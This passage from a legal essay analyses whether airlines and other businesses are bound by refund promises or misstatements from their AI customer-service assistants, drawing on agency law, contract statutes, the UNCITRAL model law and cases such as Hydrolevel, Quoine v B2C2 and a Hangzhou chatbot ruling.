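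The ruling on enquiries helps the airline's customer, who had no duty to compare the assistant's answer with the conditions of carriage unless something about the answer looked wrong. The ruling on silence helps her less. The broker could see that the directors were reading Mervyn's e-mails. If airline staff read the assistant's conversations each week and do not correct its refund answers, customers don't know this, so the staff's silence cannot lead them to believe that the assistant has authority.

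For the same reason, hidden instructions do not protect the airline. DeMott cites *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.*, a 1917 case about the company's "tone tests", recitals at which singers performed live so that audiences could compare them with their recordings. Edison's agent was allowed to hire singers only if their pay depended on the takings from each recital. He hired them on ordinary terms, without that condition, and never mentioned the limit. The court held Edison to the ordinary terms. The novelty of comparing live singing with recordings gave the singers no reason to expect conditions that were otherwise "unheard of" for recitals.

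An instruction telling an AI subagent never to promise refunds resembles the limit on Edison's agent. The customer cannot read the instruction, and she usually doesn't know the subagent exists. The limit matters only if the airline tells her about it, for instance through a warning next to the chat window. How clear that warning has to be is a separate question.

Her belief still has to be reasonable, and *Kidd* suggests that a court would ask what is normal in the trade. Airlines sell plenty of partly refundable tickets, so a $400 refund on a $900 fare would not seem odd. Some promises are much harder to believe. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a 2026 essay by Hinojosa on the website of a Syracuse University law journal, opens with a February 2026 social media post about a small British business. A customer had reportedly spent an hour persuading its chatbot to create a discount and keep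 raising it. At 80%, the chatbot produced a coupon code, and the customer used it for an order worth thousands of pounds. The ordering system rejected the code, and the owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. A person who needs an hour to extract a discount probably suspects that the shop would not approve it.

Apparent authority can outlast actual authority. Under section 3.11 of the Restatement, it ends only when the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent still has authority. Suppose the airline decides on Monday that its assistant should no longer discuss refunds. If the assistant is still answering refund questions under the same name on Friday, customers who ask then have as good a claim as those who asked on Monday.

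### A false letter on the society's stationery

*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) is the leading American case about an organisation whose name gave weight to somebody else's false statement. The society, known as ASME, is a non-profit that then had more than 90,000 members. It publishes technical codes, mostly written by volunteers from the industries concerned. The codes are advisory, but 46 states had adopted the one for boilers, and a manufacturer whose product failed to meet it was at a great disadvantage.

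A boiler can explode if it runs low on water, so ASME's code required a device that cuts off the fuel when the water drops too far. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. Hydrolevel sold a rival version with a time delay, and in early 1971 it won over an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas. The Supreme Court's opinion, available on FindLaw, describes what McDonnell & Miller did next.

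John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, who worked for a boiler insurance company. Together they drafted a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code, worded to get the answer no. Another McDonnell & Miller executive signed it. ASME's office followed its routine and passed the letter to Hardin. He then answered the question he had helped to write, and by labelling his reply "unofficial" he avoided showing it to the rest of the subcommittee. W. Bradford Hoyt, a full-time ASME employee, signed the reply without checking its substance and sent it out on ASME stationery on 29 April 1971.

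McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then told customers that Hydrolevel's device failed the code. Hydrolevel heard about it months later from a former customer and demanded a correction. The subcommittee, which James now chaired, voted to confirm the letter, and ASME sent Hydrolevel a reply confirming it. James's part came out only in 1975, when he testified before a Senate subcommittee. Hydrolevel sued ASME and two companies that either employed the men involved or owned their employers. The two companies settled. By the time of the trial, Hydrolevel had sold everything it owned, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

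The trial judge refused to instruct the jury that apparent authority was enough, and told jurors to hold ASME liable only if it had ratified its volunteers' actions or the volunteers had acted to further its interests. The jury still found ASME liable. The Court of Appeals upheld the verdict on the simpler ground that the volunteers had acted with apparent authority, and the Supreme Court agreed. Five justices joined the opinion, a sixth agreed only with the result, and three dissented.

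The opinion, by Justice Harry Blackmun, traced the harm to ASME's reputation. Hardin's personal opinion of a competitor's product would have carried little weight, but his answer mattered because it went out in ASME's name. Blackmun rejected two narrower rules that ASME proposed. The first would have made ASME liable only if it ratified what its volunteers did, so it could have avoided liability by knowing as little as possible about their work. The second would have required that Hardin meant to benefit ASME, but the effect on the market was the same whether he did or not.

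ASME's procedure resembles an AI system that presents the work of several components under one name. One contributor wrote the text, another put the organisation's name on it without checking it, and the reader saw only the name. The argument about ignorance also applies to AI, because an airline that could escape liability by showing that nobody had read its assistant's answers would have a reason not to read them.

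The case offers weaker support on other points. It interpreted the federal antitrust laws, and Blackmun relied partly on their aim of protecting competition. Unlike the airline's customer, Hydrolevel was a competitor and had not been misled by the letter. Hardin was also a person, so no one had to ask whether he could hold authority at all.

### Vendors and strangers behind one brand

That last problem may disappear in Version B, in which a vendor's tool returns an outdated refund rule, because the vendor is a company and can be a legal agent even though its tool is a program. The customer could argue that the airline made the vendor look like part of itself. The obvious objection is that she had never heard of the vendor, so she could hardly have believed that it had authority.

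Courts have dealt with a similar objection in cases about franchises, in which an independent business trades under a well-known brand. In *Miller v. McDonald's Corp.* (1997), Joni Miller bit into a heart-shaped sapphire in a Big Mac at a McDonald's in Tigard, Oregon. A separate company, 3K Restaurants, owned and ran the restaurant under a licence. McDonald's argued that it was not responsible for 3K's food, and the trial court agreed. Miller had assumed that McDonald's ran the restaurant, and said she went there because she expected the same quality as at its other restaurants.

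The Oregon Court of Appeals sent the case back for trial because a jury could find that McDonald's had held 3K out as its agent. McDonald's made its franchisees use the same name, menus, uniforms and general appearance so that customers would see a single business. Miller did not know about 3K, and this helped her case because McDonald's had deliberately created the impression that misled her.

A vendor's tool inside the airline's assistant is, if anything, harder for the customer to notice than the franchisee 3K was in *Miller*, because its output arrives in the assistant's own words. *Miller* is still an imperfect precedent, because it concerned careless food preparation, not a false statement or promise. Most people also know that fast-food chains use franchises, and a jury could have decided that Miller should have known too, but far fewer customers know which firms supply an airline's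 refund tool.

The analysis changes if the airline shows the tool's answer under the vendor's name, for example in a box that reads "Estimate supplied by FareCheck" (an invented company), because the customer can then see that a different business produced the figure. She may still reasonably believe that the airline has approved FareCheck to quote its refund rules, since the airline put the box on its own refunds page. But the evidence now resembles that in the railcar case, where a visible connection between two businesses left open what one could do for the other. The wording of the box would matter a great deal, since she could take "Your refund, calculated by FareCheck" to mean that the airline will pay the amount shown, but not "See what other sites say about refunds."

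In Version C, the assistant copies a false rule from a stranger's travel blog. The blogger has no apparent authority because the airline never presented the blogger as its representative. The customer therefore has to argue that the assistant itself had apparent authority to state the airline's refund rules. Her argument is the same as in Version A, where an AI subagent invents the rule, if the assistant rewrote the passage as the airline's rule, but much weaker if it quoted the blog by name.

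### Whether a program can have apparent authority

In Versions A and C, the customer can meet all four elements of the test and still face the objection that no person held the authority. On a strict view, the objection succeeds and apparent authority doesn't apply. DeMott, who had just finished drafting the Restatement, compared an "electronic agent" to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024), an article from the law firm McDermott, takes the same view of chatbots.

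The Restatement leaves a little room for argument because section 2.03 refers to an "agent or other actor" without specifying that the actor must be a person. The phrase is probably there to cover people who were never appointed or who have lost their position, such as a dismissed salesman still calling on customers. Section 3.05, on who can act as an agent, refers to "any person", which also favours the strict reading that the actor must be a person.

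Companies gain little by winning this point. An employer can sometimes escape liability for an employee who goes off on a "frolic" of their own, but according to DeMott, the user of a program has no such excuse, even for an unexpected malfunction. Under the strict reading, the customer's claim therefore depends on attribution again.

Hinojosa rejects the strict reading, arguing that existing doctrine covers customer service chatbots and that courts can apply it without recognising them as legal persons. Hinojosa gives three reasons a customer would trust a chatbot: its branded interface, its official customer-service role and its assurances in conversation. The first two are manifestations by the company. The third comes from the chatbot, so under the ordinary rule it should not count unless the chatbot's words are already the company's own.

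The essay argues mainly from fairness. It says a business that saves money by replacing staff with software should pay for the software's mistakes, because the business chose and supervises the system, while customers cannot tell an authorised promise from an unauthorised one. This is a good reason for liability, but it is closer to an older doctrine than to apparent authority. The American Law Institute's previous Restatement recognised an "inherent agency power", meant to stop an enterprise from benefiting from its agents' work without being liable when they overstepped their authority. According to DeMott, the current Restatement dropped this power, partly because it could let a third party bind a principal even after learning that the agent had exceeded its limits. A court that relied on fairness alone would revive a rule that the current Restatement's drafters chose to leave out.

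Other scholars want to extend agency law more generally. Chopra and White, in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, argue for legal personhood for artificial agents. Kolt cites them among writers who suggest treating AI systems as "constructive agents", which are agents in law even though they cannot agree to the role. But Shawn Bayern, whom Kolt also quotes, thinks agency law "needlessly complicates" the law's response when algorithms do something unexpected. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, offer a compromise that treats AI systems as "non-personal agents" whose conduct the law attributes to people and companies. They propose five factors for deciding when to treat a system's conduct as intentional, including whether its makers designed it to win users' trust. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, note that these factors are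 not yet part of any recognised legal test.

The dispute can also be avoided by asking only how the deployer presented the system. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of British legal experts, adopted a test of this kind for negligent misrepresentation. As the law firm Slaughter and May summarises it, the test is whether the business held the chatbot out as communicating on its behalf. This keeps the useful parts of apparent authority, namely the company's conduct and the customer's reasonable belief, without requiring anyone to decide what kind of thing the chatbot is. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, reports that a working group of Singapore lawyers briefly considered whether agency rules could make a deployer responsible for an AI system's actions, then decided to concentrate on contract and tort.

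*Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) argues that the choice between apparent authority and attribution makes no difference, because a bot is a tool under its deployer's control and, even if it were a legal agent, its activity would still bind the deployer. The second half of this argument goes too far, because an act outside both actual and apparent authority does not bind the principal. In the case of the $400, every approach except the strictest gives the customer the same answer, and even under the strict reading she can still rely on attribution. In a case like the 80% discount, apparent authority gives the shop a clear defence that the customer's belief was unreasonable. Under attribution, the offer is the shop's own, so the shop would need another defence, such as the rules on mistake in contract law or on reasonable reliance in tort. The result may often be the same, but the two sides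 would be arguing about different questions.

### Why governments are different

If the customer had been dealing with a US federal agency, her reasonable belief would usually not have helped her, whether a person or an AI had made the promise. The rule comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947). In the spring of 1945, the Merrills, Idaho farmers, applied to a federally owned corporation to insure 460 acres of spring wheat. They told the local committee that handled its applications that they were replanting 400 of those acres on land where they had sown winter wheat. The committee said the whole crop was insurable, and the corporation accepted the application. Drought destroyed most of the wheat that summer, and the corporation refused to pay for the replanted acres because its regulations did not allow it to insure them.

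The Idaho courts ruled for the farmers. The Supreme Court accepted that a private insurer might well have had to pay, but ruled five to four for the corporation. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that its representative has exceeded their authority, even if the representative did not know its limits. The corporation had published its regulations in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, so the regulations bound the Merrills whether or not they had read them. Frankfurter quoted an older opinion by Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes: "Men must turn square corners when they deal with the Government." Justice Robert Jackson, dissenting, thought it absurd to assume that farmers knew what the Federal Register contained.

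The Supreme Court went further in *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a case like Version B except that people gave the wrong answer. Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder, received a disability pension and asked Navy staff how much he could earn without losing it. They told him a rule that Congress had since changed. He took on extra work, earned too much under the new rule and lost six months of pension. The Court held that he could not recover it, because the Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only as Congress has provided by law, and an official's mistake cannot change the law.

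This reasoning applies whether or not the adviser is human. If a federal benefits agency's chatbot tells a claimant that she qualifies for a payment that the statute denies her, she will not get the money, even if the chatbot has an official name and appears on the agency's website. She would not have a good tort claim either. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for many wrongs committed by its employees, but it excludes claims arising out of misrepresentation, the kind that succeeded against Air Canada. States and cities have their own rules, and some state courts make exceptions when strict enforcement would be especially unjust.

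## When a system's promise becomes a contract

Private companies lack the government's protection, so a promise from an airline's assistant can become part of an enforceable contract. The customer in the airline example has good reason to argue that it did, because she would recover more for breach of contract than for negligent misrepresentation.

In common law countries, a contract usually requires an offer, an acceptance and consideration, which is something each side gives or promises in exchange. A court decides whether someone made an offer by asking how a reasonable person would have understood their words and conduct, and mostly ignores their private thoughts. This rule makes automated sales fairly easy to handle. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), a case in the English Court of Appeal, Lord Denning held that the owner of an automatic car park had made an offer by holding the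 machine out as ready for customers, and that a driver had accepted it by driving up to the entrance, without any employee needing to know he was there.

Unlike a car park machine, which offers terms its owner chose in advance, an AI assistant can produce terms that nobody chose. The company may then argue that none of its staff agreed to the promise, or that the promise was a mistake.

### A computer reinstates an insurance policy

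An American insurer made both arguments in the Tenth Circuit's *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst* (1972). Alfred Bockhorst, of Kansas, had let his car insurance lapse in August 1969. At about 12:45 a.m. on Saturday 4 October he had an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he posted a cheque for six months' premium and told State Farm's local agent, Richard Dame, about the accident. Dame sent the cheque on to the regional office without mentioning the accident or when he had received the payment.

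On Monday, Dame told a claims adjuster what had happened. The adjuster told the claims superintendent, who warned the head of the division handling the cheque. Meanwhile, State Farm's computer, which had no record of the accident, automatically reinstated the policy from 12:01 a.m. on 4 October, 44 minutes before the crash. The company posted the reinstatement notice on 10 October and waited until 18 November to tell Bockhorst that he had no cover.

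The dispute was about waiver, which means deliberately giving up a known right. State Farm had the right to refuse to cover an accident that had already happened. It argued that it had never waived this right, because the computer's reinstatement of the policy was unavoidable and the division responsible learned of the accident too late to stop it. The judges ruled for Bockhorst. The reinstatement was avoidable, since Dame could have reported the accident when he forwarded the cheque. "If the computer does not think like a man," Judge Alfred Murrah wrote, "it is man's fault." Several employees had also known the facts by 6 October, and the court held that a company is responsible for the combined knowledge of its departments.

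The ruling supports the airline's customer in that a company cannot escape a commitment merely because a machine issued it, but it helps her less on the rest of her claim. State Farm's staff had all the information they needed four days before the notice went out, while nobody at the airline knew about the $400. The court could also trace the computer's error to one person's specific omission, and it reasoned that a computer acts only on the information and directions that people give it. That was a fair description of the machine in Missouri, but it is less accurate for a language model that makes up a refund rule when its instructions and sources contain none.

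### American statutes on automated contracts

Two laws address transactions in which a program acts without a person reviewing what it does. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999) is a model state law that every state except New York has adopted, and the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (E-SIGN, 2000) is federal. Both call such a program an "electronic agent", but the term does not make it a legal agent.

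Section 14 of the uniform act allows a contract to arise between two such programs, even if no person knew what the programs were doing or looked at the resulting terms. It also allows a contract between a program and a person, which covers a customer who buys a ticket through an assistant. The airline therefore cannot defend itself by proving that no employee saw the conversation. But section 14 leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary contract law, so it does not settle whether the refund was one of those terms.

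Under Section 9 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, and the record's effect depends on the context and on any agreement between the parties. On its own, this rule is nearly circular for an AI system, because the dispute is about whether the output was the company's act. The official comments help, because they describe an electronic agent as its user's tool and treat its actions as the user's. The drafters had programs with fixed instructions in mind, but they recognised that programs might one day act autonomously and left it to the courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent.

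E-SIGN does less than the uniform act. Under 15 U.S.C. 7001(h), nobody can deny a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound." E-SIGN does not define when an action is attributable, so a court still has to look to state law, including the uniform act and the cases on attribution.

Neither statute has a special rule that releases a company from a contract when its program makes an error. Section 10 of the uniform act lets an individual cancel the effect of their own error, such as ordering 100 tickets instead of 10, if the program offered no chance to correct it and they act promptly. A company whose program makes the error has to rely on the general law of mistake.

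Customers may soon use their own AI systems to buy tickets. Section 14 covers a contract between two programs, but the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit points out that the law is unsettled on when a consumer's AI binds the consumer. That will probably depend on what the consumer authorised, what the business could reasonably believe and which confirmations the software required. It is also unclear whether a consumer has agreed to terms that only their software has seen.

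### The United Nations model law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) completed its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, and UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with a guide for legislators. The model law has legal force only in countries that enact it. Its rules are more explicit than the American ones and separate questions that courts often treat as one.

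Under Article 5, as under section 14, lack of human review alone does not invalidate a contract. Under Article 7, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing a system's actions, that procedure applies. Otherwise the action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", and an unexpected result alone does not change this. The guide tells courts to look for the person with the strongest link to the action, considering factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled how it operated and who benefited.

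A complaint in China shows why the factors are useful. *被AI客服“答非所问”折磨？* (*People's Daily* 人民日报, 2026) reports that a man surnamed Li listed a used sound card for 1,000 yuan on a resale platform and accepted the platform's offer to let its AI handle the sale. When a buyer haggled, the AI agreed to 400 yuan, and Li closed the order after he noticed. Li chose to use the AI and would have received the money, while the platform controlled how it bargained. Under Article 7, the sale would probably be attributed to Li, because he used the AI to sell his goods. He might then have a claim against the platform, but the model law leaves that question to other rules.

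The airline is in a similar position in Version B, where a vendor's tool returns an outdated refund rule. In its earlier texts, UNCITRAL assumed that each party, or someone acting for it, ran its own system. In the new model law, it assumes that companies also use systems that others run and over which they have limited control. The airline is still the user despite that limited control, and any claim it has against the vendor is a separate matter.

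Attribution does not settle liability, because Article 7 expressly leaves its legal consequences to other law. Under Article 8, the other party cannot rely on a system's action if the company could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the company did not expect it. The drafters let countries leave this rule out because many thought existing law was sufficient and some feared that a special rule would interfere with it.

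The airline would probably fail both conditions. A company that lets a language model answer questions about refunds should expect it to get some of them wrong, and the customer had no reason to think the $400 was a mistake.

Companies that trade with each other can settle much of this in advance. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft of standard terms for this purpose, written for the European Law Institute, which has not yet approved them. But a passenger who asks a question in a chat window has usually not agreed to any such terms.

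### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

Most legal systems sometimes let a party out of a deal it made by mistake, especially if the other side knew about the mistake. In *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com* (2005), a Singapore online shop had accidentally priced laser printers worth S$3,854 at S$66 each. Six buyers ordered 1,606 of them during the night, and the shop's system automatically confirmed the orders. Singapore's Court of Appeal held that there was no contract, because the buyers had known that the price was an error.

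This rule is harder to apply when no person on either side is watching. The same court considered that situation in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded there with its own software. On 19 April 2017, an oversight during changes to Quoine's systems cut off the program that supplied most of the exchange's orders, leaving few orders on the market. Quoine's platform then calculated that some customers who had traded with borrowed money no longer had enough to cover their debts, and automatically closed their positions by buying ether with bitcoin at whatever price was available.

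B2C2's offers were almost the only ones left. Its software was offering ether at about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market price, because Maxime Boonen, a B2C2 director, had programmed that price as the default when the software found too few orders to calculate one. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for about 309 ether, which were worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day. B2C2 sued on the basis that Quoine's terms made completed orders irreversible.

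Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake and that B2C2 could not keep the benefit. Because the trades were made between two programs, the judges had to decide whose state of mind mattered. Both programs were deterministic, meaning that they always produced the same output from the same input, so the majority asked what Boonen, who had written B2C2's program, knew or believed from the time he programmed the default price until the trades took place. If he had chosen the price expecting that someone would one day pay it by mistake, B2C2 might have lost. The majority accepted that he had chosen it to protect B2C2 in abnormal conditions. It also found that the buyers had made no mistake about the price itself, because the platform had bought on their behalf as designed. They had wrongly assumed that the platform would never behave like this.

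Four of the five judges therefore upheld B2C2's contract claim. Jonathan Mance, a retired judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He thought the law should ask what an honest and reasonable trader would have concluded on learning of the trades, and he thought such a trader would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong. His approach has a practical advantage, because a person who programs a default price years earlier will rarely have any particular trade in mind. But it could leave traders less sure that a completed trade will stand.

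The majority's method works poorly for AI assistants. Boonen chose the figure of 10 bitcoin himself, so a court could ask him why. Nobody at the airline chose $400, and the people who wrote the assistant's instructions may never have thought about refunds. A language model can also give different answers to the same question. The court considered only deterministic programs and did not decide how to identify the relevant knowledge for less predictable systems.

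The difficulty is smaller when a program deals with a person. In the airline case, the airline is the party claiming a mistake, so the important question is what the customer knew, and she can testify about that. The shopper in Hinojosa's essay, who talked a chatbot into an 80% discount, looks more like the buyers of the S$66 printers.

### A chatbot promises 100,000 yuan

A Chinese court declined to enforce an AI system's promise to a user who had not bought anything. In June 2025, a man surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, it insisted that it was right. According to City News Service, it added: "If the generated content is incorrect, I will compensate you 100,000 yuan," or about $14,400. After Liang showed it the university's admissions information, the chatbot admitted its error and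 suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He did, asking for 9,999 yuan.

The court dismissed the claim, neither side appealed, and the ruling is final. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), a commentary by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, noted in February 2026 that the judgment itself was not public, so lawyers were working from the court's announcement of 29 December 2025. The provincial newspaper *Zhejiang Fazhi Bao* (浙江法治报), in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), lists four reasons why the promise did not bind the company that ran the chatbot:

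- An AI system is not a person in Chinese civil law, so it cannot act as a company's messenger, legal agent or representative.
- The company had not used the chatbot as a tool to form or communicate an intention to pay.
- Neither common social understanding nor trade practice gave Liang a reasonable basis for relying on a randomly generated promise.
- Nothing showed that the company had ever indicated that it was willing to be bound by what the chatbot generated.

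The reasoning about tools conflicts most clearly with the other authorities. Under Article 7 of the model law, an action being unexpected would not by itself prevent attribution, and the Hamm court treated a chatbot's false titles as the company's own statements even though nobody had intended them. If a company had to intend each promise, no invented promise would bind a deployer. Courts elsewhere could accept the reasoning about reliance much more easily. A court applying the American or UN rules could attribute the words to the company and still find that no reasonable user would have taken them as a serious offer. In a common law court, Liang would also have had to show that he gave something in return for the promise.

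Liang's claim in tort failed as well. The court classed the chatbot as a service, so the company was liable only if it was at fault. The company had told users prominently that answers might be wrong, and it used common techniques to improve accuracy, including looking up documents before answering. Liang also could not prove that the error had made him miss a chance to apply or spend any money.

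The ruling gives an airline little help, because the chatbot in that case was not answering for a seller. Its operator had never offered to pay for errors, whereas an airline sells refundable tickets and invites questions about them. The China Consumers Association makes the same distinction, according to *下周AI客服新国标实施* (2026), published by the financial website 中金在线. It separates general chatbots, whose output is not a merchant's formal promise, from customer service AI that a business deploys itself. A national standard for AI customer service came into force on 1 September 2026. Wu Yansong, who helped to draft it, told *People's Daily* that businesses cannot refuse to honour promises merely because an AI made them. The standard is voluntary and this is his reading of it, but it suggests that a Chinese court could treat the airline's customer quite differently from Liang.

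### Why $400 or $250

The customer can claim the $400 only if the refund was a term of her contract. Just before she bought the ticket, the assistant told her what the airline itself would do, and a reasonable buyer could easily take that as a promise. An answer about another country's visa rules would be different, because the airline does not control those rules and buyers do not expect it to guarantee them. If she had asked only after paying for the ticket, she would have given nothing in return for the promise. American courts can sometimes enforce such a promise if the person reasonably relied on it to their detriment, but they may then limit the award to what fairness requires.

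The airline's best defence is probably the written contract. Conditions of carriage may rule out refunds, state that they are the whole agreement and bar staff from changing them. In many American states, a final written contract prevails over earlier statements that contradict it. Courts are less willing to let such clauses defeat a claim for misrepresentation, because that claim is about how the company persuaded the customer to sign.

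She does not need a promise to claim negligent misrepresentation, and the amount she can recover depends on what she would have done without the false information. In each case below, she paid $900 and had to cancel. The rival's ticket was nonrefundable unless marked otherwise in the table.

| Situation | Contract | Negligent misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|
| She would have bought the rival's $650 ticket | $400 | $250 |
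| She would have bought the $900 ticket anyway | $400 | Nothing |
| The rival's $650 ticket came with a $100 refund | $400 | $350 |
| The rival's ticket cost only $450 | $400 | $450 |
| She asked about refunds only after paying | Usually nothing | Usually nothing |

Unlike the contract award, the other award depends on the customer's alternatives and can be the larger of the two. It also requires evidence of those alternatives, such as a saved search for the cheaper flight. If the airline had lied deliberately, many American states would let her recover the value of the promise in tort as well, but the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* does not allow this for careless statements.

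She might also ask to undo the purchase. In American contract law, a buyer can generally cancel a contract if an important false statement led her to make it, even if the seller was careful. She could then claim the full $900, provided she acted promptly after learning the truth. A court might hesitate if the flight had already left with her seat empty.

US airlines have a further defence that hotels and shops lack. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 prevents states from enforcing their own laws on airline prices, routes and services. In *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), a dispute about frequent flyer miles, the Supreme Court held that the Act blocked claims under an Illinois consumer fraud statute but allowed customers to sue the airline for breaking its own promises. The same reasoning could block a claim that an airline's assistant carelessly misdescribed a refund. The customer might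 then have only the contract claim, and the case could depend entirely on whether the conditions of carriage exclude what the assistant told her.

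## Ratification: accepting an unauthorised statement afterwards

The customer's claims so far have rested on what the airline did before she paid, but what its staff do after discovering a mistake can also matter. Suppose a human clerk promises her the $400 without permission, and his manager hears about it, decides to let it stand and keeps her $900. The manager has ratified the promise, so the airline owes the $400 as if the clerk had always had permission to offer it. Version D raises the same possibility for an AI system, because people at the airline notice the unauthorised $400 credit and leave it alone.

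### What counts as acceptance

Sections 4.01 to 4.07 of the Restatement contain the main American rules. The person must have acted for the principal or claimed to, and the principal must then show consent, in words or through conduct that would make little sense without it. The Ninth Circuit's *Henderson v. United Student Aid Funds* (2019), a case about a chain of debt collection firms, borrows the Restatement's example of a used-car salesman who has no permission to make public statements for the dealer and defames a competitor during a television appearance. If the dealer congratulates him on the appearance, the dealer has ratified the defamation.

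The principal must also know the material facts, and it cannot accept only the favourable part of the deal. If an airline discovers that a clerk made an unauthorised sale by promising a refund, it cannot keep the sale and refuse the refund. In the United States, ratification comes too late if the customer has already withdrawn from the deal, but in England the principal can still hold her to it.

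DeMott, in *Ratification*, explains the rules as a compromise between binding principals only to what they have really accepted and preventing them from treating outsiders unfairly. She illustrates the first aim with *Siener v. Zeff* (2008). A lawyer settled his client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission, cashed the cheque and disappeared. The client then recovered $25,000 from a state bar fund for clients, and the other driver's insurer argued that this ratified the settlement. A Colorado court held that taking the fund's money did not clearly amount to ratification, since nothing in the paperwork indicated that it would. By the same reasoning, an airline that sends an unhappy customer a $50 voucher has not necessarily accepted an unauthorised promise of $400.

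Ratification can be unfair because the principal can wait. DeMott compares the right to ratify to an option, which its holder can exercise after seeing how the deal turns out. The staff in Version D are in a similar position, because the credit costs the airline nothing unless the customer cancels. American law does not require the principal to tell outsiders that it has ratified, so an internal note with the words "leave it" could be the customer's best evidence.

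### A loan guarantor and its debt collectors

Shyriaa Henderson defaulted on her student loans, and USA Funds, which had guaranteed them, took them over. It hired Navient to service its loans, and Navient hired debt collectors. Five of them called Henderson with recorded messages, every 30 to 40 minutes by her account, on a number she had never given in connection with the loans.

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act generally forbids calling a mobile phone with an automatic dialler or a recorded voice unless the person has consented. Henderson sued the whole chain, but the trial court lacked jurisdiction over Navient and several collectors. That left USA Funds, which had no contract with the callers, and the judge ruled in its favour without a trial. In March 2019 the Ninth Circuit reversed that ruling, two to one.

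USA Funds argued that it had nothing to ratify because the collectors had never been its agents. Judge Dorothy Nelson answered that ratification can create an agency relationship where none existed, provided the actor pretended to be an agent. The collectors had told borrowers they were calling about a loan USA Funds owned, and they negotiated and took payments on its behalf. A year earlier, in *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services*, the court found no ratification when a marketing firm sent unlawful text messages with a link to a lender's website. According to the American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency*, this was because the firm was neither an agent nor a purported agent of the lenders.

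The judges then disagreed about what USA Funds knew. It could see Navient's daily, weekly and monthly reports on the collectors. Its audits in 2000, 2009 and 2010 had found calls to numbers that borrowers had not agreed to. USA Funds recorded these as "improper collection practices" and asked Navient to correct them. Navient kept using the same collectors, USA Funds did not object, and the loan payments kept coming in. USA Funds also knew that borrowers had sued some of the collectors over their calls.

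The majority thought a jury could conclude from this that USA Funds had actual knowledge. If not, it could find "willful ignorance", meaning USA Funds knew enough to make a reasonable person investigate and accepted the benefits without doing so. Nelson contrasted USA Funds with the home security manufacturers in a 2018 case, who had investigated complaints about their retailers' calls and dropped the offenders.

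Judge Jay Bybee dissented. Collectors may lawfully use automatic diallers, and federal regulations require lenders to search for missing borrowers' phone numbers. Only combining the two is unlawful, and the audits did not show that anyone had combined them. The entries could have referred to ordinary wrong numbers. The record also showed that USA Funds reported problems to Navient and asked for corrections. Bybee thought the majority had turned ratification into strict liability, or liability without fault.

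Bybee has the better argument on actual knowledge, because an auditor who finds a call to a wrong number learns little about how the collector dialled it. The majority's argument on wilful ignorance is stronger, but it relies partly on the claim that USA Funds received no information about calling practices. That claim fits poorly with the opinion's earlier statement that USA Funds reviewed a collector's calling notes when it had a problem with that collector. The court decided only that a jury should hear the case. The Ninth Circuit denied a rehearing in May 2019, and Bybee was the only member of the panel who voted for one.

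The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction now sets a stricter test. *4.7 Ratification*, revised in March 2025, requires the principal to have made "a conscious and affirmative decision" to approve the acts with full and complete knowledge of the relevant events. A jury given only this wording could easily clear a company that suspected a problem and chose not to investigate.

### When the first actor is a program

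Ratification means affirming an act "done by another", and the Restatement treats a program as an instrument of the person who uses it. If a court takes the AI subagent in Version D to be the airline's tool, the airline granted the credit itself, so there is no other actor whose conduct it could ratify and the customer does not need the doctrine. She has more trouble if a court refuses to attribute the credit to the airline, as the Chinese court did with the chatbot's promise of 100,000 yuan. Strictly, the credit would then be nobody's act, and the airline would have nothing to ratify.

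The airline's staff could still make her a new promise, but a promise made after she paid is usually unenforceable. Ratification would help her more because the original promise would then take effect from when she bought the ticket.

A court could also apply the doctrine by analogy, since its purpose is to hold people to what they knowingly accept, and the airline knows what it is accepting whether a clerk or a program issued the credit. LiveLaw's *Law Of Agency And AI Agent* suggests that Indian courts might ask whether someone whose AI system bought shares without permission ratified the purchase by knowingly taking the benefit. There is little case law. DLA Piper (2026) found no American decision comparable even to the Canadian and German chatbot rulings as of June.

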